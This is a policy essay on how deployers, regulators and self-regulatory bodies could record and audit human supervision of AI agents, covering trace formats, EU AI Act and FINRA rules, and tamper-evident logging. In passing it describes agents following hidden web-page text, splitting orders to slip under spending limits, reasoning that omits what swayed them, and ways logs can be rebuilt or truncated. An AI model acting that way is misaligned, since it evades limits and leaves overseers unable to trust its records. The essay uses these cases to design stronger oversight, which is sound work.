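Financial regulators, by contrast, can use nearly any record a firm keeps as evidence against it. They can give credit to firms that report their own violations, but they don't have to. FINRA requires its members to report many of their own violations within 30 days and gives credit only to firms that do more than the rules require, for example by compensating customers quickly. The SEC has had a similar policy since 2001, when it took no action against a company that had investigated and reported its own accounting problems.

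A pilot can check the FAA's four conditions before deciding to report, but a brokerage firm has to guess how much credit it will get, and its lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. Such enforcement can therefore lead firms to write entries that reveal nothing, such as "reviewed, no issues". The brokers who discussed business on WhatsApp may have been trying to keep their messages out of the firm's archive, although many probably just found the app convenient.

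Finance still has good reasons for being stricter. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake is on board the aircraft, and so has a strong reason to prevent the next one. But a spoofer profits from misconduct and would readily report it in return for immunity. Protection makes more sense for errors that hurt the people who make them, or at least do not benefit them.

Supervising AI agents involves some of both. A tired reviewer gains little from missing a bad payment, but a deployer saves money by employing too few reviewers. This is an argument for protecting reviewers more than the companies they work for.

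### Agent logs as records of employees

Investigators need the review times, refusals and seeded-test results in an agent log, but an employer could also use them to rank staff and dismiss the slowest. Reviewers who expect this will approve faster, avoid asking for help and keep their doubts out of the log. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, already have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.

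Deployers could copy the aviation gatekeeper by letting a staff representative control the link between performance figures and names. But removing names does little to hide identities in a small team. If only one reviewer was on duty at 3:00 p.m., anyone with the rota can identify them. Such a team would need to combine its figures over several weeks or send them to an outside body.

A self-regulatory body would also need a separate custodian for confidential reports, as the FAA has in NASA, because reviewers would have good reason not to confide in people who might later prosecute them. The custodian could publish lessons from the reports without naming anyone, and the self-regulatory body would keep its usual access to the logs.

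Better logs would weaken one kind of protection. The employee-report program works largely because the FAA seldom has any other evidence of the mistake. If an agent log records every approval, there is nearly always other evidence, so a promise to ignore only the report would be worth little. Something like NASA's waiver would work better, because it limits the penalty even when the regulator learns about the mistake from another source. The rules might look like this:

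| Record | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Near miss reported promptly | No penalty for the person who reports it; lessons shared without names |
| Reviewer's admission of an honest oversight | No penalty for the reviewer, unless it keeps happening; the deployer must fix the cause |
| A reviewer's speed and test scores | Available to auditors and for training, but not for routine discipline |
| The agent's actions and their results | Open to the regulator |
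| Missing reviews | Open to enforcement, mainly against the deployer |
| False sign-offs and altered logs | Open to enforcement, with any related report usable as evidence |

Under these rules, a reviewer who runs out of time would be better off reporting an item as unreviewed than marking it as reviewed. The Canaccord compliance officer who falsified his reviews had the opposite incentive, because leaving them blank would have drawn attention to him. Items reported as unreviewed also show the regulator where the deployer has too few staff. If the rules protected the deployer as well, it would have no reason to hire more.

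Deployers who alter logs cannot be protected from punishment, because every other part of the system relies on accurate logs. If they could escape punishment by confessing after somebody noticed an alteration, they could safely alter a log and confess only if they were caught.

### Describing near misses consistently

Reports from different companies are easier to compare if they describe failures in the same way. In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, consulted on sound practices for using AI and proposed encouraging financial institutions to share information about AI incidents and near misses. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), recommends a minimum taxonomy for these reports. AIUC has a commercial interest, since it insures AI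 agents and has its own standard for them, but its categories would be useful to any regulator.

Suppose the toner agent finds a fake shop and proposes a $180 payment, the reviewer approves it, and the bank blocks it. A report using AIUC's categories might read:

| Category | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of failure | Human oversight; malicious use |
| Failure mode | Erroneous action |
| Consequence | Avoided harm |
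| Detection | Bank's fraud check, after four minutes |
| Configuration and providers | Versions of the agent and model; model provider |
| Control that limited the loss | Bank's block on the payment |
| Correction and reassessment | Agent may buy only from approved sellers; retest passed |

If 50 companies reported similar cases, a regulator could see that banks were catching frauds that reviewers had approved. No single company would have enough cases to notice this. Deployers are most likely to manipulate the category for the source of failure, because they would rather blame the model's provider than their own staffing. An outside analyst could check some of the classifications against the logs.

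A regulator would also need to know how many actions the agents took. Ten near misses in 1,000 payments are much more worrying than ten in a million. AIUC separately suggests tracking the number and types of financial actions an agent can initiate, but calculating a near-miss rate requires the number it actually took.

AIUC wants safeguards for confidentiality, personal data and legal privilege when companies share these reports. Reviewers would also need to know whether their employer could use a report against them. Otherwise the reviewer in the toner case would have good reason to say nothing about the bank's block, and the company might never learn that its own check had failed.

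## What AI agent logs record today and where they have gaps

If a reviewer approves a $180 payment to a fake shop by an AI agent that buys toner, the agent's log may contain the amount, the shop's name and the time to the millisecond, but nothing about the approval. Engineers developed the common logging formats to find out why software was slow, expensive or broken, so these formats record the software's steps in detail but very little of what the reviewer did.

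### The structure of a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for records of what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation that contains a start time, an end time, an identifier and the identifier of the parent span that started it. The spans for one task make up a trace, a tree with the whole task at the top.

OpenTelemetry has added conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for operations and fields. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can use, such as a search engine or a payment system. Another kind of span covers each call to a model, which "generates a response or requests a tool call" (*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*).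 For example, the model only requests a payment, and the program around the model then makes it.

A shortened trace of a toner purchase, with invented figures, might look like this. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Span | Parent | Operation | What happened | Time | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Invoke agent: toner buyer | Whole task | 6 min 53 s | |
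| 2 | 1 | Model call | Requests a printer lookup | 3 s | 1,500 / 80 |
| 3 | 1 | Tool: printer list | Finds the printer model | 1 s | |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | Requests a price comparison | 3 s | 1,800 / 70 |
| 5 | 1 | Invoke agent: price checker | Returns a seller at $180 | 40 s | |
| 6 | 5 | Tool: web search | Finds three sellers | 28 s | |
| 7 | 5 | Model call | Picks the cheapest | 12 s | 6,000 / 200 |
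| 8 | 1 | Model call | Requests a $180 payment | 4 s | 2,700 / 150 |
| 9 | 1 | Tool: payment | Pays and gets an order number | 2 s | |

The deployer can work out the cost from the token counts. At $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million out, the 12,000 tokens in and 500 out cost about 7 cents.

The six steps directly under span 1 took 53 seconds, but the whole task took six minutes longer because the agent was waiting for the office manager to approve the payment. The trace has no span for this wait, so an investigator could not tell whether the manager was checking the seller, taking a break or dealing with a network fault.

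The table also depends on the deployer having chosen to record what the agent read and wrote. The conventions make this optional, partly because prompts and results can contain personal data. Without this record, span 9 would show that a payment tool ran for two seconds, but not how much it paid or to whom.

Linking is easier here than in the CAT because the agent's software writes the parent's identifier into each new span, so nobody has to match reports from different firms afterwards. But the format is less settled than the CAT's, where every broker reports under the same manual. OpenTelemetry still gives these conventions the status "Development", and according to Greptime (2026), a database company, each of the five releases from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. One release renamed the field for the company that supplies the model. OpenTelemetry also advises tools that use version 1.36 or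 earlier not to switch versions by default. Two deployers can therefore both follow the conventions and still produce logs with different field names.

### Where human decisions appear

Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, lists nine values for the field that describes an agent's operation. They include model calls, tool calls and document retrieval, but none is for a human decision.

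A deployer could record a reviewer's verdict in OpenTelemetry's event for evaluation results. Honeycomb suggests using this event for scores on matters such as bias, or for any other measure the deployer chooses. But the conventions do not require deployers to record a verdict there, and each might do it differently.

Some products keep their own records of permission decisions. Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code describes an event that contains the tool's name, whether its use was accepted or rejected, and the source of the decision. The source may be a user who approved one action, a user who approved all such actions in future, or a configuration file. An investigator could at least distinguish users' answers to prompts from automatic decisions.

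Standing permissions are harder to trace. Suppose that in March the office manager clicks "always allow" for purchases under $200, and in June the agent pays a fake shop. Nobody approved the June payment individually, so its trace contains no human decision. To find the responsible person, an investigator needs a record of the March click or a history of the agent's settings, and the deployer may have kept neither. Such gaps will probably become more common as people hand more permission decisions to software. Claude Code's default mode now does this.

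Interruptions usually leave some trace in the log, since the agent stops partway through a step. But a log can end suddenly because a reviewer stopped the agent, the program crashed, or somebody closed a laptop. Unless the software records the reason, an investigator may mistake a reviewer's intervention for a fault.

A reviewer's edits are better evidence of review than a click, because the reviewer usually has to read a draft to correct it, but people often make edits outside the agent's software. If an agent drafts an email to a supplier and the manager rewrites the price before sending it, the agent log contains the draft and the email system contains the final version. Someone has to compare the two to find the manager's edit.

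### Effects and handovers outside the log

A single tool call can have many effects. Suppose an agent runs a month-end script that closes old purchase orders, emails 40 suppliers and deletes draft invoices. The trace may contain only one span, with the command and the script's output, "done". If a reviewer approved the command, the log will show one approved action, although the reviewer may not have known everything the script would do. The email server and the accounting system probably recorded these effects, but without the trace's identifiers.

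Work that passes to another agent can also be missing from the deployer's log. Honeycomb tells its customers to give every agent its own name and to have the calling agent record the handover. If the name is missing, Honeycomb displays the span as "Unknown". A deployer can enforce these practices among its own agents. But if the price checker belongs to an outside vendor, the deployer may see only span 5, with the request and the answer. Spans 6 and 7 would be in the vendor's trace, if it kept one.

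To join the two traces, the deployer has to send an identifier with the request, and the vendor has to record it and share its log. Broker A similarly sends Broker B a routed order ID. SEC Rule 613 required both brokers to report, but a vendor may have no duty to do so unless its contract includes one.

### What the reviewer saw

The log can show that someone answered a permission prompt but not what the prompt said. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI system's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove the override but not which model version made the recommendation, what confidence score the clinician saw, or what other information was available.

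The toner agent's approval prompt may have read only "Pay $180?", or it may also have shown the shop's name and the age of its website, which was one week. A reviewer who approved the payment after seeing the second version was much more careless than one who saw only the first. If the vendor has since redesigned the prompt, it may be impossible to tell which version the reviewer saw. The deployer could save the prompt exactly as it appeared on the screen. That would show what information the reviewer had, but not whether they read it, which is especially uncertain late in a day of similar requests.

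### Reasons that models give

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. An investigator might hope to learn from this text why the agent chose the fake shop, much as a manager's notes can explain an approval.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 percent.

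Newer models may do better or worse, and answering an exam question is very different from making a purchase, but the same thing could easily happen to the toner agent. If a seller's web page contained hidden text telling AI agents to prefer that seller, the agent might follow it and then mention only price and delivery time.

An agent's written reasons are still worth keeping. If an agent writes that it will split a $380 order in two to stay under its $200 limit, that is strong evidence of what went wrong. Reasons that look innocent are much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Some model providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, so the deployer may not have the full text.

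### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how most commercial agents handle any of this. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey led by the University of Cambridge, collected public information on 30 prominent agents. It found no information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56 percent). Developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

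The AI Agent Index also rates autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher levels mean less human involvement. Agents that operate a web browser are at levels 4 and 5, where users have limited opportunity to intervene partway through a task. Agents for businesses are at levels 1 and 2 during design, but at levels 3 to 5 in use. A vendor could therefore have excellent records of how people supervised an agent during design, but those records would contain little information about how customers supervise it.

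The Index is better evidence that outsiders can check little than that the logs are poor. A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, because a developer may give detailed logs to paying customers without describing them publicly. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 percent responded, and only four companies made substantive comments.

### The EU's AI Act

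The European Union's AI Act has explicit rules on logs and human oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. These include some AI in regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit. An agent that shortlists job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that buys toner would not.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. Four articles matter most here:

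- **Article 12** says high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The events must help people to identify risks and to monitor the system in use.
- **Article 14** requires providers to design systems so that people can understand them, override them and stop them.
- **Article 19**, as reprinted in RGPD's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
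- **Article 26** requires deployers to do the same. They must also monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Suppose an agent rejects 500 job applicants and a personnel manager oversees it. The employer must choose a competent manager and keep the agent's logs, but none of the four articles expressly requires a record that the manager looked at any of the rejections. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers what the manager must be able to do, and its *Article 26* covers who the manager must be.

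The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as using software to match a face in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The log must identify both people, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Even this log does not show how carefully they checked the match.

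*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. Its reasoning is that many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible, poor delegation or weak oversight, and a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not show these. The paper is right about what such logs miss, but its reading of the law is more doubtful. The legislators required the names of human verifiers for biometric systems, so a deployer could argue that they deliberately left out this requirement for all other systems.

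A sensible deployer would keep such records anyway, because it may have to convince an authority that it met its duty to assign oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many companies would offer only an organizational chart as evidence. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what the reviewer may decide, what should trigger an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A provider could also require a record of reviews in its instructions for use, which deployers must follow.

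Six months is a short time for finding failures of supervision. The two BofA Securities traders spoofed for over six years, and a firm that deleted its logs after six months would have lost most of the evidence. Financial institutions have to keep these logs with their other regulatory records, usually for longer. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control, so neither the deployer nor the provider has to keep a log that only a subcontractor holds.

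None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to keep any data it needs to check compliance. Such an order could preserve a log beyond six months, but only if it arrives before the company deletes the log.

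### FINRA's suggestions and its existing rule

FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which sets out its concerns for 2026, has a new section on generative AI. Besides the prompt logs and version records mentioned earlier, it suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions and where to keep a human in the loop. The risks it lists include agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*.

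The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that FINRA describes these measures as things firms "may want to consider". They are not new rules, although GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* expects FINRA's examiners to ask firms about them. DLA Piper reads FINRA's report as expecting some human oversight, modified quality testing, or both. If that reading is right, a firm might satisfy FINRA with good tests and few human reviews.

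FINRA's older supervision rule, Rule 3110, is stricter. Its requirement for written reviews of the firm's securities transactions should cover any order an agent places for the firm.

| Source | Event logs | Evidence that a person supervised |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | System must be able to record events | Names of verifiers, for remote biometric identification only |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | None, but the system must allow oversight |
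| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Keep for at least six months | None expressly, but deployers must assign competent people |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Suggested | Human review suggested |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | None specific to AI | Written evidence of reviews of transactions and communications |

Only the 3110 row has a general and binding duty to record reviews, and FINRA wrote that rule for human brokers. The rule also lets firms focus on their riskiest transactions, so an agent's order may still go through without anyone reviewing it.

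### Draft logging standards

Standards bodies are working out what the logs required by the AI Act should contain. A company that follows an officially recognized European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, so these standards may affect deployers' logs more than the Act's own wording does.

Two standards on AI logging were still drafts in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A European standard that builds on it, prEN 18229-1, had reached the stage at which national bodies comment.

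The international draft seems to go further than the Act on human oversight. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the edition from Germany's standards body DIN, lists human oversight as a trigger for log entries, along with automated monitoring and events in the system's operation, such as software errors. It also has a section on access to logs by third parties, which could include an auditor. The European draft stays closer to Article 12. The table of contents of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a heading for the people involved in a review only under remote biometric identification.

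A separate European draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight into reviews after the event, interventions after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has sections on overloaded reviewers and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Comments closed on 7 October 2026. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has issued a guideline on human oversight for use until the standards are ready.

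The European standards bodies have also decided to skip the usual final vote on some AI standards, to save time, if the first round of comments is favourable. They will then address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first published standard could therefore omit records of human reviews outside biometrics even if a commenter asked for them.

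## Keeping agent logs complete and unaltered

Even a standard requiring a record of every human review would achieve little if deployers could rewrite the records afterwards. Deployers should not control the evidence used to judge them, but they normally run the software that writes the agent log, the computers that store it and the accounts that can delete it.

Several parties may have a reason to change a log. After the toner agent pays a fake shop, the deployer may want the log to show that somebody approved the payment. A reviewer who skipped a check may want to add it to the log. The vendor may want to hide a fault in its product, which is easy if it also hosts the logs. The agent's own access is also a risk. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

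US trucking has had problems with log tampering by both users and vendors. Most interstate trucks must have an electronic logging device that records the driver's hours. FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* reports that fleet operators complained of a shadow market in devices that let companies edit these logs. Heavy Duty Trucking reports concerns that some device providers edit the logs themselves. The regulator removed 38 devices from its approved list in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). The regulator doesn't usually give specific reasons, so some of these removals may not have involved tampering. But Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup* links one provider's earlier device to a driver who worked for 47 hours before a deadly crash.

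### Hash chains

The hash functions that disguise customers' Social Security numbers in the CAT can also protect a log. A common one, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the text of entry number i, and h(i) is its fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. Suppose the toner agent's log has three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

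| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes paying a shop $180 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Standing permission allows the payment | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Agent pays | a94b | 03d8 |

After discovering the fraud, the deployer changes entry 2 to "Office manager approves the payment". An auditor recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets 5f20, but entry 3 still contains a94b, so the auditor knows somebody has tampered with the log. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain, because entry 3 would contain a fingerprint that matches no remaining entry.

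However, a deployer that holds the whole chain can rebuild it. The deployer replaces a94b with 5f20 in entry 3, which changes entry 3's fingerprint to e6b7, and then updates each later entry in the same way. The new chain passes every check. An ordinary laptop could rebuild a million short entries in seconds, and only somebody who had kept the old final fingerprint, 03d8, could detect the change.

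### Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

Digital signatures make rebuilding harder. They would stop a reviewer who can edit the log file but lacks the secret key, though not a deployer that controls the key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the internet's main standards body, makes signatures optional and uses the agent's own key to sign entries. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) instead proposes a separate program that controls the agent's access to services and signs the log.

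A trusted timestamp adds evidence of when an entry existed. The deployer sends the fingerprint 03d8 to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. If the deployer rebuilds the chain on Friday, it cannot get a timestamp from Tuesday for the new version. But it could have obtained timestamps for two versions on Tuesday, one with the manager's approval and one without, and later shown whichever it preferred. The deployer would have to plan ahead, but software could do this automatically for every risky payment.

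To prevent this, the deployer can regularly lodge its latest fingerprint with an outside witness that accepts only one history per log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing agents' actions from a separate computer, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites its entire log, the change can be detected only by comparing the log with such an outside copy. A deployer that lodges a fingerprint every hour can still rewrite any entries made since the last one. An hour is probably too short for most deployers to discover an accident, but a reviewer who skips a check knows it immediately and would have time to change the entry before the next fingerprint is lodged.

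The agent's business partners can also act as witnesses to its log. *Agent Authenticator* attaches the log's latest fingerprint to each signed request, so the shops and banks that receive the requests also receive the fingerprints. The deployer could then rewrite the log unnoticed only if none of them compared their fingerprints with it.

### Certificate transparency

The web already has a large system of this kind. Before a browser trusts a website, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 an intruder broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates. Google engineers then developed certificate transparency, which puts certificates in public logs:

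1. A certificate authority submits a certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed receipt, promising to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours.
3. The log regularly publishes a signed tree head, or STH, which contains the number of certificates and a single fingerprint of them all.
4. Independent monitors download the certificates, recalculate the fingerprint and compare the two.
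5. The browser rejects certificates that do not have enough receipts. Chrome has required certificates issued after April 2018 to support the system, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*.

The logs use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. They hash the certificates' fingerprints in pairs, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. To prove that a certificate is among the million it holds, a log has to supply only about 20 other fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. With a simple chain, it would have to supply every later entry.

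The monitors can catch very small faults. In June 2021 a monitor called Cert Spotter found that its own fingerprint for the first 65,569,149 certificates in the Yeti 2022 log did not match the published one. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) traces the difference to a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the faulty fingerprint and could not repair the log, so browsers had to stop relying on it for new certificates.

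Monitors have also caught a log publishing two conflicting histories. In February 2017, a log run by the security company Venafi restored itself from an outdated backup after a cloud outage. For about two minutes, it gave nine monitors a history that it later contradicted (Ayer, 2017, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*). Two of Google's monitors missed the error because they happened to check just before and just after it.

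Venafi said that it had lost no certificates, and Ben Laurie of Google argued that the log should be allowed to continue if Venafi could prove this. Ayer replied that outsiders could not distinguish Venafi's conduct from that of a malicious log. Google stopped trusting the log in March 2017, as Venafi's own account confirms. An SRO would face the same choice if a deployer blamed a bad backup for a broken chain. Leniency would be fairer to honest deployers, but dishonest ones would soon start falsely blaming bad backups.

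Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, a log never added certificates it had promised to add. Most of the known causes were design or configuration errors, so the record is stronger evidence that the system catches accidents than that it catches deliberate cheating. A cheat could show a false history to selected people only. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposed evidence system for agents, adopts an existing defence against this, in which several independent witnesses sign each tree head before anyone accepts it.

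A monitor also has to act on what it finds. When a Cloudflare log lost data in 2025, the company's own monitor detected the problem but did not raise an alert, as Valenta (2025) explained in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*. An outsider had noticed it too. Fewer outsiders could check agent logs, because the records are confidential, so an SRO would have to monitor them itself or pay somebody to do it.

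### What a perfect chain leaves out

Hash chains and witnesses protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries, but not its completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. If the toner agent makes a payment that is never recorded, every fingerprint will still match.

A check that reads only an agent's log cannot reliably confirm that a person approved every email the agent sent, however good the log's signatures are. Zhao (2026) proves a version of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in one case, and in another sends the same two plus a third without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so the check must give the same answer in both cases.

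*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested logging in the software that runs coding agents. The researchers added a hash chain to one program's log, then made the program omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The widely used program SWE-agent left some of the model's requests out of its log in 19 of 28 runs that the researchers had not tampered with.

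Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect altered logs. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, human panels identified only 37 percent of them as altered. One AI model identified 85 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered logs.

### Gateways, sequence numbers and outside records

Certificate transparency avoids most of this problem by making unlogged certificates useless. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log an advance version of each certificate before issuing the final one. Deployers could apply the same rule to agents by sending every action through a gateway, a separate program that records the action before allowing it. For example, only the gateway would hold the password for the company's bank account, so an agent that bypassed the gateway could not make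 payments.

*HANSARD* (2026) proposes recording agents at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to the agent's memory, and delegation. An agent has to stop if its gateway fails, and gateways do not record anything that bypasses them. For example, if an employee gives the agent a company card number to type into a website, the payment gateway will not record the purchase.

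Sequence numbers help reveal deleted entries. If the gateway numbers the payments and the log contains 41, 42 and 44, an auditor knows to ask about 43. But a deployer that can rebuild the chain can also renumber it, so the deployer should lodge the latest number along with the fingerprint. Numbers alone also cannot reveal when someone has cut off the end of a log, because 41 and 42 look complete without 43. *Agent Authenticator* therefore includes a regular signed "heartbeat", which makes it possible to detect that recording has stopped even when the agent is idle.

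The best check on completeness is to compare the log with records that the deployer does not control, much as the CAT checks one broker's report against another's. Banks record payments, cloud companies record server changes, and suppliers record orders. The auditor should look for entries missing from either side. A payment that appears only in the bank's records suggests an omission from the log, while one that appears only in the log may be invented or may have failed.

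Dai and colleagues built a second record of this kind, which logged the traffic between the agent's software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. It exposed all 28 false logs that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in that test matched the second record exactly, so checking against them could still catch a deployer that rewrote both of its own records.

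The second record should be as close as possible to the action's real effect. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the log and the record of the model's traffic both showed a pass. They could expose the change only because they had separately recorded whether the test program itself reported a failure.

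Matching an agent's log against another record can also leave the cause of a discrepancy unclear. In an example from Zhao, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's correctly signed log shows three. Either the agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth. Zhao treats a gateway run by another team as independent of the agent's operators. That is reasonable when a company checks one of its own teams, but an SRO investigating the whole company would need a record from outside it.

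Human reviews leave fewer records in outside systems than payments do, but an approval can go through a separate sign-in service instead of the agent's own chat window. In another of Zhao's examples, the chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server had no record of an approval.

### Storage, confidentiality and deletion

Storing text is cheap. The toner purchase used about 12,500 tokens, or roughly 50 kilobytes at four characters per token. A million such tasks would fill 50 gigabytes, which would cost $1 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Keeping a second record roughly doubles the total. Dai and colleagues needed a second record only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but theirs grew to 2.78 times because they kept every version of files that some agents repeatedly rewrote. Screenshots of what reviewers saw would take up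 much more space.

Keeping data confidential is harder. Sharif's format keeps customers' data out of the log by storing only hashes of what the agent read and wrote. But short texts are as easy to guess from their hashes as Social Security numbers, especially if the text is only "approved" or "refused". The deployer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it and keeping the number secret until an auditor needs it.

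People may also have a legal right to make a company delete their data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing sensitive content separately and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. The deployer can then erase a customer's message and still prove that it existed and what decision followed. The system also adds an entry recording the erasure.

After an accident, a deployer could erase an embarrassing message and cite privacy. The erasure entry should therefore record who asked for the erasure and why, and the deployer should suspend erasures of anything relevant to an investigation. EU data protection law makes exceptions to erasure for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

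### Lodging only fingerprints with an SRO

A deployer could keep the content of its log and send an SRO only the log's latest fingerprint and entry count every minute. The SRO would return a signed receipt with the time. At 32 bytes each, a year of fingerprints would take up about 17 megabytes per deployer, or 54 gigabytes for an SRO with 3,200 members, about as many as FINRA has. Someone who stole the fingerprints and counts would learn how busy each deployer's agents were, but not what they did.

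After an incident, the SRO would demand the relevant entries, recalculate their fingerprints and compare them with the ones it already held. With a Merkle tree, the deployer could prove that one entry belonged to the log without revealing the others. The SRO should choose which entries to see, since a deployer would offer the ones that made it look best. Because the SRO knows how many entries there are, it can pick some at random even when nothing has gone wrong.

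| Question | What the SRO could learn |
|---|---|
| Did somebody change an entry after the deployer lodged its fingerprint? | Yes, once the deployer hands over the entry |
| Did the deployer stop lodging fingerprints for an afternoon? | Yes, immediately |
| Was an entry true when the software wrote it? | No, without other evidence |
| Did the agent do something that nobody logged? | No, without a gateway or an outside record |
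| Do several deployers' agents show the same suspicious pattern? | No, without the content |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing fingerprints of records on a blockchain, and it also claims only that its method can support proof that a record existed and has not changed. The biggest loss for an SRO that held only fingerprints would be the ability to search the records. It would need a complaint, an accident or a random check to know where to look, whereas FINRA can look for spoofing across every broker because it has the orders themselves.

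Fingerprints also cannot restore lost content. If a deployer destroys a damaging entry and blames a failed disk, the SRO can prove that the entry existed but not what it contained. Deployers could reduce this risk by leaving an encrypted copy of the log with an outside custodian and giving the key to someone else, so that the custodian could not read the log and a copy would survive if the deployer destroyed its own.

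## A minimum record of human supervision

An examiner from a self-regulatory body reading an agent log wants to know whether a person really supervised the agent. Common logging formats record little about this, so the schema below has only the fields needed to answer the examiner's questions. It combines the rules and enforcement cases already described, but no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

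### Questions and fields

| Field | Meaning | Question answered | Who generates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: type and target | What the agent proposes to do, and to whom | What would happen? | Gateway |
| Action: reversibility | Whether, and until when, somebody can undo it | How much depends on the review? | Gateway, from the deployer's written rules |
| Action: risk class | Low, medium or high, with the version of the rules | How thorough should the review be? | Gateway, from the same rules |
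| Actors: agent | Identifier and version of the agent and its model | Which software acted? | Gateway |
| Actors: deployer | Code for the firm that answers for the agent | Which member is responsible? | Self-regulatory body |
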